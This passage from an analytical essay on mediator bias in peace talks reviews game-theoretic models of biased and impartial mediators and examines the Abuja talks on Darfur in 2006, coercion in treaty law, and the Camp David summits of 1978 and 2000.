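The model also covers only one round of talks. A mediator that expects to work again has a reputation to protect, because a party that catches it exaggerating will discount its next warning. Kydd later argued that reputation and repeated dealings could make impartial mediators credible. That would help the United Nations more than an envoy sent to settle one war.

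### Models that reach other conclusions

Later theorists changed Kydd's assumptions and often got different answers. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, built on an early draft of Kydd's model and concluded that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two define a mediator without bias. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care about the terms, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator may prefer a particular outcome, as long as it lies between the two settlements under discussion. Rauchhaus's mediator is therefore worse off if one side concedes too much. The two results are compatible if the mediators to distrust are those who care only about getting an agreement signed.

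#### When the mediator can keep secrets

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) defend an unbiased mediator who has no money, soldiers or independent information, and who learns about each side in confidential meetings. They find that such a mediator can prevent war as effectively as an arbitrator whose verdicts are binding.

The mediator does this by sometimes hiding a side's weakness from its opponent. In an invented example, war destroys a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, and a strong side can expect three quarters of the remainder against a weak one. A strong side then expects 0.6 of the original total from fighting a weak opponent and 0.4 from fighting another strong one, so it would reject an equal split if it knew its opponent was weak. The mediator proposes an equal split whenever both sides report the same strength. If the reports differ, it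 sometimes proposes 0.6 for the strong side and 0.4 for the weak one, and sometimes an equal split. A strong side offered an equal split therefore cannot tell whether its opponent is weak, and it accepts if the chance of that is no more than half.

This helps the weaker party, which could expect only 0.2 from war. It gets 0.4 when the mediator proposes the unequal division, and 0.5 when its weakness stays hidden. But a weak party would always claim to be strong if the claim carried no risk. The mediator must therefore commit to walking away in some cases where both sides claim to be strong, even though war will follow.

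A mediator that cannot accept failure cannot commit in advance to walking away. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may then work no better than direct talks. This is a serious limit because, according to Zartman and Touval, some mediators step in when a war threatens their own interests, and walking away would harm those interests. Hörner and colleagues also accept that some bias may be best when a mediator has independent information to pass on, as Kydd's mediator does. They differ from Kydd mainly on whether a mediator can bind itself in advance.

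#### Which friend the mediator has

Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, objects to Kydd's assumption that the mediator has independent information, since Haig presumably learned from Margaret Thatcher's government that Britain would fight. In Salamanca's model, the mediator gets its information from one party, the agent, and passes on a deliberately blurred version to the other, the principal, who must decide what to do. In his example, the agent is a group of rebels who know their own strength, and the principal is a government that must choose how far to reform. The mediator is biased if it commits to passing on information in the way that serves one party best on average.

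For most parameter values in the model, bias makes no difference. If the rebels are very likely to misrepresent themselves, no mediator can help. If they are less likely to do so and the conflict of interest is mild, either kind of mediator works. Bias matters when misrepresentation is unlikely but the conflict of interest is severe. In that case, only a mediator biased towards the government succeeds, because one biased towards the rebels protects them by telling the government nothing.

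In the model, σ measures the conflict between the two sides. It is the amount the government's preferred policy changes with the rebels' secret, divided by the amount the rebels' own preferred policy changes. Suppose the secret is which of two equally likely situations holds. The rebels want a policy of 0 in one and 1 in the other, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one it wants. If the government wants 0 and 3, σ is 3. An uninformed government chooses 1.5, and the rebels lose 1.25 on average. An informed one chooses 0 or 3, and the rebels lose 2 on average, so they do better by keeping the secret. If the government wants 0 and 1.5, σ is 1.5, and revealing the secret cuts the rebels' average loss from about 0.31 to about 0.13. Revealing it helps the rebels only when σ is below 2.

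This agrees with Kydd that the party that needs information can benefit from a mediator who favours it, but rebels will not necessarily accept a mediator who favours the government. Salamanca finds that they should refuse when the conflict is so severe that this mediation would hurt them whatever private information they hold. In milder conflicts, only some rebels would benefit, but the others still accept because refusing would reveal what they are hiding. Their freedom to refuse therefore protects them less than it appears to, even though nobody has threatened them.

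#### Who gets the better terms

Kydd expects a biased mediator to succeed by getting concessions from the side it favours. He predicts that in successful mediations, that side will concede more than parties with an unbiased mediator do on average. He cites a study by Christopher Gelpi in support, but admits that many of the great powers it covers may have used rewards and punishments.

Jongjae Lee's *Biased Mediation* reaches the opposite conclusion about the terms of a settlement. In the paper, biased mediators can be as good at making peace as unbiased ones, by proposing a larger share for the party they favour and giving the other party a better chance of a peaceful settlement. Both parties accept a biased mediator when they know little about each other and the bias is not too strong. On this account, a mediator friendly to the stronger side would give the weaker side a better chance of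 peace but a smaller share, whereas Sadat hoped to gain land through Washington.

The difference is that Kydd's mediator changes only what the side it favours believes, while Lee's designs proposals in that side's interest. In the terms Zartman borrowed from Höglund and Svensson, Touval's case for bias works best when the mediator has past ties to one side but does not slant the proposals towards it.

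#### Friends who would fight

Svensson's *International Mediation Bias and Peacemaking* sets out four ways in which a mediator's bias can help. Svensson has argued that biased mediators make sure an agreement protects the side they favour, while impartial ones find it hard to give credible security guarantees. A party that fears what will happen after it disarms may need this protection more than it needs honest information from a mediator.

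Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, makes a similar argument about great powers. In her model, strong bias shows that a power is willing to use force to secure an agreement, so the warring parties are certain that it will enforce a settlement, and peace is likely. A moderately biased power tends to fail because the parties doubt that it would fight. An unbiased power does better than a moderately biased one because it looks for terms that both sides find acceptable. Favretto supports the model with American and British interventions in the Balkans.

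She argues that a power ready to fight for one side can demand concessions from that side's enemy, whereas Touval's mediator gets them from the side it favours. The threat helps the weaker side if the enemy is winning, but if the enemy is already losing, the mediator's bias weakens it further.

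## The charge that pressure falls on the weaker side

Touval expected a biased mediator to get concessions from its friend. Critics of mediation expect the concessions to come from whichever side can least afford to refuse. Their argument needs four premises, although few of them set it out this way:

1. The mediator wants an agreement.
2. The parties' positions do not meet, so at least one of them has to move.
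3. Moving the weaker party, or the one that depends on the mediator, costs the mediator less than moving its opponent.
4. The mediator takes the cheaper course.

If all four premises hold, most of the pressure falls on the weaker or dependent party, even if the mediator bears it no ill will. The third premise is the most doubtful. A weak party may be easy to press because it has few friends who could make trouble for the mediator, while a dependent party may be easy to press because the mediator controls something it needs. In the Sinai talks of 1975, each of these reasons applied to a different party.

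### Who makes the charge

The critics disagree about why mediators behave this way. The Norwegian historian Hilde Henriksen Waage, who has studied the Oslo talks of 1993, stresses the mediator's weakness. She said in an interview, *Searching the Archives for a Missing Peace* (Syse 2020), that a small bridge-builder like Norway cannot easily change the stronger party's policies, particularly when the United States backs that party. If so, the mediator can get concessions only from the weaker party.

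Rashid Khalidi, a historian who advised the Palestinian delegation in Washington before Oslo, blames the mediator's loyalties. According to a 2014 review of his book *Brokers of Deceit* in Reviews in History, he thinks the United States has been too busy acting as "Israel's lawyer" to make a good-faith effort. Khaled Elgindy, another former adviser to the Palestinians, describes an American "blind spot" about the conflict. Brookings' *Democracy Resurgent in Europe(?) and Israeli Elections*, which introduces his book, traces it to the Balfour Declaration of 1917. A blind spot could produce the same lopsided pressure as loyalty without any intention to favour Israel.

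Laurie Nathan, a South African specialist who worked on the African Union's mediation team for Darfur, blames haste. In *Towards a new era in international mediation*, Nathan criticises "power-based diplomacy", in which mediators try to bully parties into a quick settlement. The objection applies to pressure on any party, strong or weak.

The doctoral student Afa'anwi Che, writing in E-International Relations, replies more directly to Touval. Che argues that biased mediators tend to protect the side they favor rather than press it for concessions, and so entice or coerce the other side into conceding. That side may then reject the agreement or go back to war.

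These explanations call for different remedies. If loyalty is the cause, a neutral mediator should do better. Waage's explanation suggests that a neutral mediator without power would still leave the weaker side to make the concessions. If the cause is the wish for a quick deal, even a mediator who sympathises with the weaker side may press that side to concede.

### How the mediator's costs decide whom it presses

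In an invented example, two sides divide 100 points. The stronger side expects to get 60 from more fighting, and the weaker side expects 15. Each side's chance of accepting an offer rises by 4 percentage points for every point the offer exceeds what that side expects from fighting, and each side decides independently.

A division of 72.5 to 27.5 leaves both sides 12.5 points above their fallbacks. Each side then has a 50 percent chance of accepting, so the chance that both accept is 25 percent. Any other division makes this chance lower. At 80 to 20, for instance, the stronger side's chance of accepting rises to 80 percent but the weaker side's falls to 20 percent, so the chance that both accept drops to 16 percent.

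A mediator who wanted only an agreement would therefore propose 72.5 to 27.5 without threatening anyone. The weaker side gets the smaller share because it has the worse fallback, so the terms reflect power but no added pressure. Now suppose the mediator can take 10 points off either side's fallback, for example by threatening to stop supplying it with arms.

| What the mediator does | Fallbacks (stronger, weaker) | Likeliest agreement | Chance that both accept |
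|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens neither side | 60, 15 | 72.5 to 27.5 | 25% |
| Threatens the weaker side | 60, 5 | 77.5 to 22.5 | 49% |
| Threatens the stronger side | 50, 15 | 67.5 to 32.5 | 49% |

Threatening either side nearly doubles the chance of agreement, by the same amount. A mediator who cares only about getting a deal will therefore choose the threat that does less harm to its own interests, and loyalty to one side is one of several such interests. It will threaten the weaker side if threatening the stronger one would lose it a military base or votes at home, but will threaten the stronger side if the weaker one has more powerful friends.

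The two sides need not be equally easy to satisfy for this result to hold. If the stronger side's chance of accepting rose by only 2 percentage points per point, the most likely agreements would stay the same and either threat would still nearly double the chance of a deal. But the result depends on the threats being equally effective, and they may not be if one side relies more on the mediator or resents the threat more.

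### The Darfur talks at Abuja, 2006

In 2003, rebels in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, rose against the government in Khartoum. The government responded with its army and an Arab militia, the Janjaweed. *No Ownership, No Peace* (Nathan, 2006) cites figures showing that by 2006 the war had killed an estimated 350,000 people and driven almost two million from their homes. The African Union opened a seventh round of peace talks in Abuja, the Nigerian capital, in November 2005.

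The rebels were weaker than the government and divided among themselves. The Sudan Liberation Movement had split into two factions that were fighting each other. Minni Minawi led the faction with the stronger army. Its fighters came mainly from the Zaghawa, who made up about 8 percent of Darfur's people. Abdel Wahid al-Nur had fewer fighters but wider support, above all among the Fur, who made up at least a quarter of the population. A third group, the Justice and Equality Movement (JEM), was small and had ambitions for the whole of Sudan.

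#### Five days to decide

The United Nations, the African Union and donor governments set one deadline after another from December 2005 to the end of April 2006. The Sudanese parties ignored these deadlines because nothing happened when they missed them. The mediators had to take them seriously, since donors paid their expenses in arrears and kept warning that the money might stop. According to the Pulitzer Center, the April deadline became firm once the American deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, had an assurance that Khartoum would admit UN peacekeepers after an agreement.

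On 25 April the mediators presented an 86-page draft in English on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. It covered power-sharing, compensation, a ceasefire and the disarmament of the Janjaweed. The Arabic version, which most of the rebel negotiators needed, was not ready until 28 April and contained serious mistranslations. The rebels asked for three weeks to study the draft, and the mediators refused. By 30 April the government had accepted it with reservations and the rebels had rejected it.

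The mediators then extended the deadline twice, by 48 hours each time. Zoellick and the British development minister, Hilary Benn, flew in to amend the draft, and President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria led the final sessions. Zoellick raised the number of rebel fighters who would join Sudan's army and security forces to 8,000. De Waal, who advised the mediators, writes in *‘I will not sign’* (2006) that Zoellick indicated Minawi's men would get 80 percent of these places. Benn worked to improve the rebels' political representation.

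#### Who signed and who refused

Minawi privately promised Zoellick his support on 4 May, then announced that he opposed the agreement. Zoellick replied, "I can be a very good friend, but I am a fearsome enemy." The exchange appears in Sudan Tribune's *Darfur peace, when US Zoellick lost patience* (2006), a reprint of a Washington Post report. Minawi also heard that the Security Council might add him to its list of sanctioned Sudanese if he refused. He signed on 5 May, hours after learning that his brother had died in the fighting. He told de Waal the next day that he had calculated the balance of forces and knew he had to sign.

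Obasanjo thrust his fist in Abdel Wahid's face, accused him of betrayal and dragged him by the collar into another room. The US Embassy in Abuja's cable *Darfur Peace Agreement Signed After Intensive Negotiations* (2006) records that American officials reminded Abdel Wahid of the consequences of impeding peace. Others asked whether he wanted to be compared to Foday Sankoh and Jonas Savimbi, notorious rebel leaders from Sierra Leone and Angola. He still refused to sign, and so did JEM.

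About a week later Abdel Wahid wrote down his remaining demands. He wanted $100 million in compensation for war victims, on top of the government's initial $30 million, and one more ministerial post in each of Darfur's three states. He also wanted his troops to monitor the disarmament of the Janjaweed and help protect returning refugees. Khartoum's chief negotiator, Majzoub al-Khalifa, agreed on security but was evasive about the rest. The Americans insisted that nobody could change a word of the agreement.

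Minawi's signature made it harder to win over the other rebel leaders. Zartman concludes that leverage over Minawi produced an agreement that excluded his rivals and so reduced the mediators' leverage over them. Part of the reason, according to de Waal, is that Minawi would have looked foolish for signing early if Abdel Wahid had got better terms by waiting.

The agreement did not bring peace. Crowds in the displaced people's camps protested, and Minawi's forces joined the government in attacking communities that supported Abdel Wahid. By November the Sudan Liberation Movement had split into as many as a dozen groups. Minawi officially held the fourth-highest post in the government, but de Waal describes him as effectively its prisoner.

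#### How far Abuja supports the charge

Outside governments wanted a deal to stop the killing. Donors were also tired of paying for the talks, and Washington wanted less tension with Khartoum, which it regarded as an ally against terrorism.

The government had already accepted the draft, which could by itself explain why the mediators pressed the rebels, but the draft was also easier for the government to accept. Before the mediators presented it, Majzoub had spent days bullying the head of the power-sharing team to keep his party's majority in every state legislature. The African Union defended the compromises in the text by pointing out that the rebels had not won the war. That describes the balance of power fairly, and it resembles the division of 72.5 to 27.5 in the invented example. A strong party that has shaped the draft can accept it and leave the weaker one looking like the obstacle.

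Pressing Khartoum would also have been harder and riskier. Russia and China opposed tough sanctions in the Security Council, and the United States wanted to protect the 2005 agreement that had ended the war in southern Sudan. According to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, the main incentive at Abuja was an American promise to move towards normal relations with Khartoum once it had settled the conflict in Darfur. The organisation also says that threats to sanction individuals led only to lists of names.

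Khartoum also came under some pressure. Earlier threats of sanctions had applied to all the parties, and in the last days the government had to accept amendments that the embassy described in a cable as favouring the rebels. The embassy had an interest in praising American work, but de Waal also saw Sudanese generals pacing the hotel car park, alarmed at Zoellick's changes. Still, the pressure was unequal in the final days, when the government faced demands for concessions and was promised better relations, while the rebel leaders received personal threats as well as promises.

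The Abuja talks give much less support to the idea that weaker parties are easier to pressure into an agreement. Minawi had the strongest rebel army, and the foreign dignitaries pressed him particularly hard because they thought peace depended on it. Abdel Wahid was weaker on the battlefield and, in Nathan's judgement, the only leader who keenly wanted a settlement, yet he held out. Part of the reason is that, according to de Waal, he wanted a guarantee of foreign intervention "like in Bosnia", and an adviser had promised him he could get it by waiting. Minawi, by contrast, thought he could get the large role the Americans had in mind for him only by signing.

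Nathan adds that weak parties often protect themselves by refusing to compromise. The rebels were inexperienced negotiators, afraid that the government would outwit them or attack once they had made concessions. A mediator may therefore choose to pressure the weaker side because it is easy to threaten, and then find that the threat does not work.

We cannot tell from the Abuja talks what a patient mediator would have achieved. De Waal thinks that with more time the mediators could probably have found a formula Abdel Wahid would accept. During the talks, however, de Waal told reporters that the draft was the best the rebels would ever get, according to PBS NewsHour (2006). Nathan is more cautious. The parties had barely negotiated for months, and he accepts that the talks might have dragged on without result.

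### Nathan's rule for mediators

In *Mediation in African conflicts*, Nathan accepts that civil wars often need sustained pressure to make fighting less attractive and talks more so. But Nathan argues that the pressure must not come from the mediator, because a mediator who punishes a party will lose its trust, much as a biased referee loses the trust of a football team. Nathan also distinguishes signing an agreement from consenting to it. The parties have to carry out the agreement and defend its compromises to their own supporters, and they are unlikely to do either for terms that others wrote and forced on them.

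Nathan's model is the mediation in Mozambique by Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay community. Its mediators were under heavy pressure to finish quickly because people were dying every day. They refused to rush because they thought forcing people to agree would be useless, and the talks took more than two years to end the war in 1992. Nathan contrasts this with Kissinger's attempt in 1976 to sell a plan for majority rule in Rhodesia with threats and promises. The plan emboldened the white government, and the liberation movements rejected it.

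Some of Nathan's other evidence is compatible with Touval's view. South Africa offered to mediate in Zimbabwe while openly supporting President Robert Mugabe, and the opposition eventually rejected South Africa as biased. Touval would expect this rejection if South Africa could not get concessions from Mugabe.

It is also hard to keep the mediator and the enforcer separate. At Abuja, some of the governments that paid for the mediation also threatened the parties and rewrote the text. Even a clean separation would mainly protect the mediator's reputation. At Lancaster House in 1979, Mozambique, which was not the mediator, threatened to close the guerrillas' bases, and this left the Patriotic Front with little choice. Outside governments could still press the weaker side under Nathan's rule if they found it easier to press.

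### When pressure on the weaker side is wrong

The usual defence of pressure is that a bad peace may be better than more war. De Waal made this case in Index on Censorship's *Darfur* on the day of the deadline. He called the agreement good and workable, and warned that refusal would bring a large government offensive. Khartoum launched one later that year. A leader who holds out for better terms also risks the lives of other people, most of whom have no say in the decision.

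In the invented example, pressure on the weaker side makes peace much more likely, but nearly all the benefit goes to the stronger side. Without a threat, the weaker side has a 25 percent chance of getting 27.5 and otherwise gets 15, an average of about 18.1. If the mediator threatens the weaker side and carries out the threat when talks fail, that average falls to about 13.6. If the threat is a bluff that the weaker side believes, it rises slightly, to about 18.7. In both cases the stronger side's average rises from about 63.1 to 68.6.

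The points measure what the negotiators want, though, and civilians may care far more about an end to the killing than about seats in a legislature. For them, a higher chance of peace could justify worse terms. This defence works only if signing the agreement brings peace. The Abuja agreement led to a new alliance between a rebel faction and the government, and to more fighting.

Consent is difficult to judge when one side is already under attack. Eric Reeves, a writer on Sudan, argued in *Why Abuja Won't Save Darfur* (The New Republic, 2006) that Minawi's faction had signed "under genocidal duress". But that duress came from Khartoum's war. A mediator adds no harm by truthfully telling a party what its enemy is about to do, but does add harm by threatening that party with sanctions. Kydd's model gives a reason to distrust even the warning when the mediator badly wants a deal.

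Withdrawing help is a harder case. A state that has planned its defence around donated weapons can end up worse off without them than if nobody had ever promised them. A threat to stop supplying them can therefore be more than a refusal of a favour, even though a government is normally free to stop giving weapons away. Pressure is hardest to defend when it leaves a party worse off than if the mediator had never been involved, and when the mediator applies it to serve its own interests.

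The people whose consent matters also do not always take part in the talks. Most Darfuris had not seen the agreement when thousands of them demonstrated against it. De Waal thinks they objected to the absence of Abdel Wahid's signature rather than to the text. Their trust in him gave his refusal to sign some authority, but it did not show that they would have chosen more war over the terms offered.

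### Coercion in the law of treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties distinguishes between coercing a negotiator and coercing a state. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it through acts or threats against its representative. The standard example is Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, whom German leaders bullied in Berlin in March 1939 until he signed away his country's independence.

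Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was obtained through the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The wording does not limit this to force by the other party, so an unlawful threat of force by a mediator could count too. But the article does not cover lawful force, so an aggressor that loses to a state acting in self-defence cannot escape the peace treaty just because it signed under military pressure.

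At the conference that drafted the convention, nineteen states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed to count economic and political pressure as force. Western governments objected that the rule was so vague it would let states escape many ordinary treaties. The nineteen did not put their proposal to a vote, and the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion. The declaration is not part of the convention and does not make any treaty void. A mediator can therefore suspend aid, delay arms or withhold recognition to get a signature, and the treaty will usually stand.

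Claims of coercion also need proof. In 1972 Iceland suggested that it had accepted a 1961 fisheries agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The International Court of Justice held in 1973 that a treaty concluded under the threat or use of force is void, but it dismissed Iceland's accusation as vague and unsupported by evidence.

The convention applies only to treaties between states, so it did not cover the Darfur agreement. If Minawi had represented a state, the threat to put him on a sanctions list would have raised a question under Article 51, because it targeted him personally. Lawyers could still dispute whether lawful Security Council sanctions amount to coercion. Even a successful claim might not help a weak party much, since voiding the peace treaty could restart the war that made it sign.

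## Camp David, 1978 and 2000

Jimmy Carter in 1978 and Bill Clinton in 2000 each invited Middle Eastern leaders to Camp David, the American president's retreat in Maryland, and pressed them to settle. They threatened to end friendships or give up on the talks, but neither threatened force. Egypt and Israel, both states that depended on Washington, reached an agreement in 1978, but Israel and the Palestinians, who had no state, did not reach one in 2000.

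### 1978: Carter, Sadat and Begin

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and the Palestinian territories of the West Bank and Gaza since the 1967 war. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt wanted the Sinai back. He also wanted Israel to make some commitment on the Palestinian territories, so that other Arabs could not accuse him of making a separate peace. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, regarded the West Bank as part of the Land of Israel. As in 1975, Egypt would be worse off than Israel if the talks failed.

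#### The secret plan of February

Carter and Sadat spent two days at Camp David in February 1978 and reached a secret understanding to force concessions from Begin. William Quandt, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, describes it in his book on the summit. According to *Who Won at Camp David?*, Commentary's review of the book, the understanding did not work.

In The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40*, Quandt returned to the February meeting and said his impression was that Carter now thought Sadat would accept the most modest of "fig leaves" for the Palestinians. If so, Carter had less reason to fight Begin over the West Bank. He was also in a poor position to win, because Begin had learned to bypass him and appeal to Congress, and from February to May the administration was fighting Congress over aircraft sales to the Middle East, which Strieff covers in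 a chapter of *President and Peacemaker*. These circumstances probably explain why Carter did not carry the plan through.

Something similar happened at the summit in September. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, an American chronology with editors' notes, reports that Sadat handed Carter a harsh opening proposal, along with three typed pages of concessions that Sadat was prepared to make. Begin was given the harsh proposal and said it read like a victor dictating peace to the defeated, while Carter was counting on the concessions.

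Carter had no such list from Begin. He therefore knew how much Egypt would concede if Israel conceded nothing, and an arrangement meant to isolate Begin had made Sadat the easier leader to press.

#### What the Americans wanted from each leader

Shortly before the 1978 summit, Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that Sadat "cannot afford a failure and he knows it". Begin, he wrote, probably believed that a failure would hurt Carter and Sadat but not himself.

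Brzezinski suggested a threat Carter could make to each leader. If Sadat wrecked the talks, Egypt would lose its special relationship with the United States. If Begin wrecked them, Carter would tell Americans how much aid Israel had received, about $10 billion since 1973, and publish his own view of a fair settlement. Carter would also be unable to defend Israel's position at the United Nations. Brzezinski did not suggest withholding aid or arms, although Washington had done so in 1975.

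He also listed the minimum that Carter should accept. The list included Resolution 242, the Security Council's 1967 formula of Israeli withdrawal in exchange for peace.

| Leader | Brzezinski's minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sadat | A five-year interim regime for the West Bank and Gaza, with no Palestinian state and later talks on borders | Sadat agreed |
| Sadat | Less than an Israeli commitment to full withdrawal and Palestinian self-determination | Sadat agreed |
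| Begin | Withdrawal under Resolution 242 as a principle on all fronts | Begin accepted only vague wording that did not mention withdrawal as a principle |
| Begin | A pause in organised settlement of the West Bank | Begin offered three months |
| Begin | Flexibility on Israel's settlements and air bases in the Sinai | Israel gave up both |

Carter got all of his main demands on the Palestinian question from Sadat and almost none from Begin. The order in which he showed his drafts may have contributed. On 10 September the Americans gave their first full text to the Israelis, who argued over it until three in the morning. The version Sadat heard the next day already included some Israeli changes, and his foreign minister's staff complained that it retreated from earlier American positions.

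#### The last three days

By then the Sinai settlements were the main obstacle to a treaty. Begin told Brzezinski that his right eye and right hand would fall off before he agreed to dismantle a single settlement. On 14 September Carter proposed leaving the matter for later talks. Sadat replied that he would negotiate only over when the settlers left.

The next morning Sadat decided to go home. He saw no hope of agreement, and he worried that if he signed a text with Carter that Begin had refused, Egypt's concessions would become the starting point for further compromises. He stayed after Carter went to his cabin and told him that a walkout would end Egypt's relationship with America and probably Carter's own presidency, according to *Thirteen Days in September*, Baker's (2014) review of Lawrence Wright's book of the same name.

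The American chronology records only that Sadat agreed to Carter's request to wait until Sunday. Its editors list no minutes of the conversation and refer readers to Carter's diary and memoirs. It is still easy to believe that Carter made the threat, because Brzezinski had recommended it in writing about two weeks earlier.

Less than two hours after that conversation, senior American officials met the Israelis to discuss the Sinai. They repeated that the United States was committed to Israel's security and ready to supply the equipment it needed. These assurances also put pressure on Israel by giving it a reason to leave its Sinai airfields, but they were far easier to accept than what Carter had told Sadat.

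That night Carter followed the February plan more closely. He and Sadat agreed to prepare a document they could both sign, hoping that Begin would sign too. If Begin refused, Carter wanted the settlements on Egyptian land to be the only issue left. Begin would then have had to explain why he had turned down peace with Egypt over a few settlements.

On Saturday Sadat offered to accept United Nations forces in the settlement area, keep the settlements standing and be flexible about timing, but insisted that the settlers had to leave. Carter went over everything Sadat would gain from success and lose from failure. In the evening Begin agreed to let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, decide. His foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, was "absolutely certain" that the Knesset would never vote to withdraw the settlers before Israel had negotiated a treaty, according to a footnote to *Note Prepared by President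 Carter*.

Sadat, however, made the vote a condition for any treaty talks, as the letters published by The American Presidency Project confirm. *Handwritten Note Prepared by the Ambassador to Israel (Lewis)* records that Carter also told Dayan that Sadat would go to the UN Security Council if the Knesset refused. Within two weeks the Knesset voted 84 to 19 for removal. Carter announced the result in the middle of a speech, according to the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation Between President Carter and Israeli Prime Minister*. Dayan had either been wrong about the vote or had claimed certainty as a bargaining position.

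#### The freeze that Sadat did not get

Carter also wanted Begin to stop building settlements in the West Bank for up to a year, to give Palestinians and Jordanians a reason to join the talks. Begin said he would answer in writing. According to Quandt in The Cairo Review, Begin offered three months in his letter, and Carter sent word that he wanted a different letter.

A quarrel over Jerusalem took up the last day. Carter told Dayan that Sadat would be flexible about settlements if Israel was flexible about Jerusalem, according to the Israeli record published as the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Conversation between US President Jimmy Carter and Israeli Foreign Minister* (2018). When Begin objected to an American letter on the city's status, Carter offered to remove quotations from earlier American statements at the UN.

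Late that day Carter mistakenly told Sadat that Israel had agreed to a freeze of about a year, and Sadat took his word for it. The day after the signing, Begin again sent the letter offering a three-month freeze. Quandt calls the failure to get a clear commitment from Begin a serious mistake.

What Begin promised is still in dispute. Carter later insisted that the promise was for five years, according to the Center for Israel Education, and Begin denied it. The official American series contains a note that Carter signed four days after the meeting, but not the contents of the meeting itself, which the Center says have not been released. The American accounts of other meetings at the summit are summaries rather than transcripts. The chronology lists a meeting of more than an hour between Carter and Begin on the last afternoon, but the president's daily log has only a one-minute telephone call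 that evening. The records are therefore poor evidence of how hard American officials pressed each man in private, though they are good evidence of what those officials planned.

#### Whether Sadat lost

According to Commentary, Quandt argues in his book that Begin prevailed over the others because he could not be moved, so Carter had to get concessions from Sadat. Quandt also doubts that Carter could have done much more. No group of American voters would have backed Carter in a fight for the Palestinians, and his support was weak even in his own party. Pressing Begin would have done Carter more political harm than pressing Sadat, which is the critics' third premise.

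The argument holds for the West Bank but not for the Sinai. Egypt recovered the whole peninsula, including its oil, and later received about $2.5 billion a year in American aid. To secure the Sinai's return, the United States had to win a painful concession from Israel, its closer ally, as Touval would expect of a biased mediator.

Sadat may not have minded much about his concessions on the Palestinians. A month before the summit, he had told American officials that Palestinian self-determination was an absolute prerequisite for more talks. By September he no longer insisted on a Palestinian state, because he wanted an agreement and knew that Begin would not accept such a state, according to the Center for Israel Education. Melvin Friedlander, whose book Commentary reviewed together with Quandt's, thinks that Sadat never cared much about the Palestinians and mainly wanted to avoid Arab criticism.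 If Friedlander is right, Carter pressed Sadat on the issue where he was most willing to yield.

The evidence suggests that Carter used his hardest threat on Sadat, who had the worse alternative to a deal, and that Sadat softened his terms the next day. But Carter may have threatened him because Sadat, unlike Begin, had packed his bags to leave. Both sides also had to concede a great deal. Carter's demands were lopsided mainly on the West Bank and Gaza, where Palestinians would have to live with the result in a way that neither Egypt nor Israel would.

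#### The party that was absent

No Palestinian took part in the summit. Past promises to Israel and an American law kept Carter's officials from direct contact with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the main Palestinian movement. Carter had sent an unofficial envoy to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat. The Americans asked whether Arafat could accept Resolution 242 while stating his objection that it ignored the Palestinian question. He said no and blamed pressure from Syria.

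The Palestinians, the weakest party, came under no pressure at Camp David in 1978 because the others did not need their signature. Begin could refuse to commit to leaving the West Bank, and Sadat could accept his refusal, without asking the people who lived there. Quandt never believed that the plan for Palestinian autonomy would lead anywhere. He also accepts that peace with Egypt made it easier for Israel to invade Lebanon in 1982 in the hope of destroying the PLO.

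The historian Seth Anziska argues that the United States, Egypt and Israel together prevented a Palestinian state. Ross (2018) replies in *Did Camp David Doom the Palestinians?* that Arafat and other leaders deserve much of the blame. Arafat did turn down an American opening in 1977, but that does not explain why two governments with no mandate from the Palestinians set terms for them.

### 2000: Clinton, Barak and Arafat

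The Oslo agreement of 1993 had committed Israel and the PLO to a settlement by gradual steps. Ehud Barak, who became Israel's prime minister in 1999, thought Israel was giving up land through these steps and getting nothing in return. He wanted to settle everything at one summit. Arafat wanted Israel to carry out what it had already promised, including a third withdrawal from parts of the West Bank and the transfer of three villages near Jerusalem.

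Robert Malley and Hussein Agha, who both took part in the talks, made the fullest case for the Palestinian side in the New York Review of Books in August 2001. Malley was Clinton's adviser on Arab-Israeli affairs, and Agha had worked on Palestinian affairs for more than thirty years.

#### What Clinton promised Arafat

Arafat did not want the summit. In June 2000 he told Clinton's secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, that it would blow up in the president's face, and he asked for more time to prepare. He also wanted the third withdrawal to take place before the summit, or else an American guarantee that it would follow even if the summit failed.

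Malley and Agha report that Clinton largely agreed with Arafat. Clinton got Barak to promise the withdrawal with or without a final deal, and privately told Arafat that he would support a "substantial" withdrawal if the talks failed. On the eve of the summit, he also told Arafat that there would be "no finger-pointing". Arafat came because staying away would have angered Washington.

None of these promises was kept. The summit opened without further preparation, Israel did not withdraw, and Clinton blamed Arafat afterwards. The evidence for the promises is Malley and Agha's account, but Dennis Ross, who headed the American team, did not deny them in his published reply.

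Barak's approach made Arafat's fallback worse. As long as Israel kept land it should have handed over, the Palestinians would have to bargain for that land again in the final talks. Barak also asked the American and European governments to warn Arafat that they would blame the Palestinians and downgrade relations if he was obstinate. Clinton's officials mostly ignored requests to "unmask" Arafat. Clinton had passed on, in his own name, Barak's promise about the three villages, and he was furious when Barak broke it. But the Americans went along with Barak's methods because they believed Barak really wanted peace.

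#### How the offers changed

The Americans made their July proposals orally and called them "bases for negotiations". They promised only a "satisfactory solution" on refugees. Clinton presented more detailed terms in December, after violence had broken out.

| Issue | Israeli position before the summit | July proposals | Clinton's terms, 23 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Bank land for Israel | More than 10% | 9% | 4 to 6% |
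| Land for the Palestinians in exchange | None | Equal to 1% of the West Bank | Equal to 1 to 3% |
| Arab East Jerusalem | A symbolic Palestinian "foothold" | Palestinian sovereignty over two quarters of the Old City, and a mix of sovereignty and autonomy elsewhere | Palestinian |
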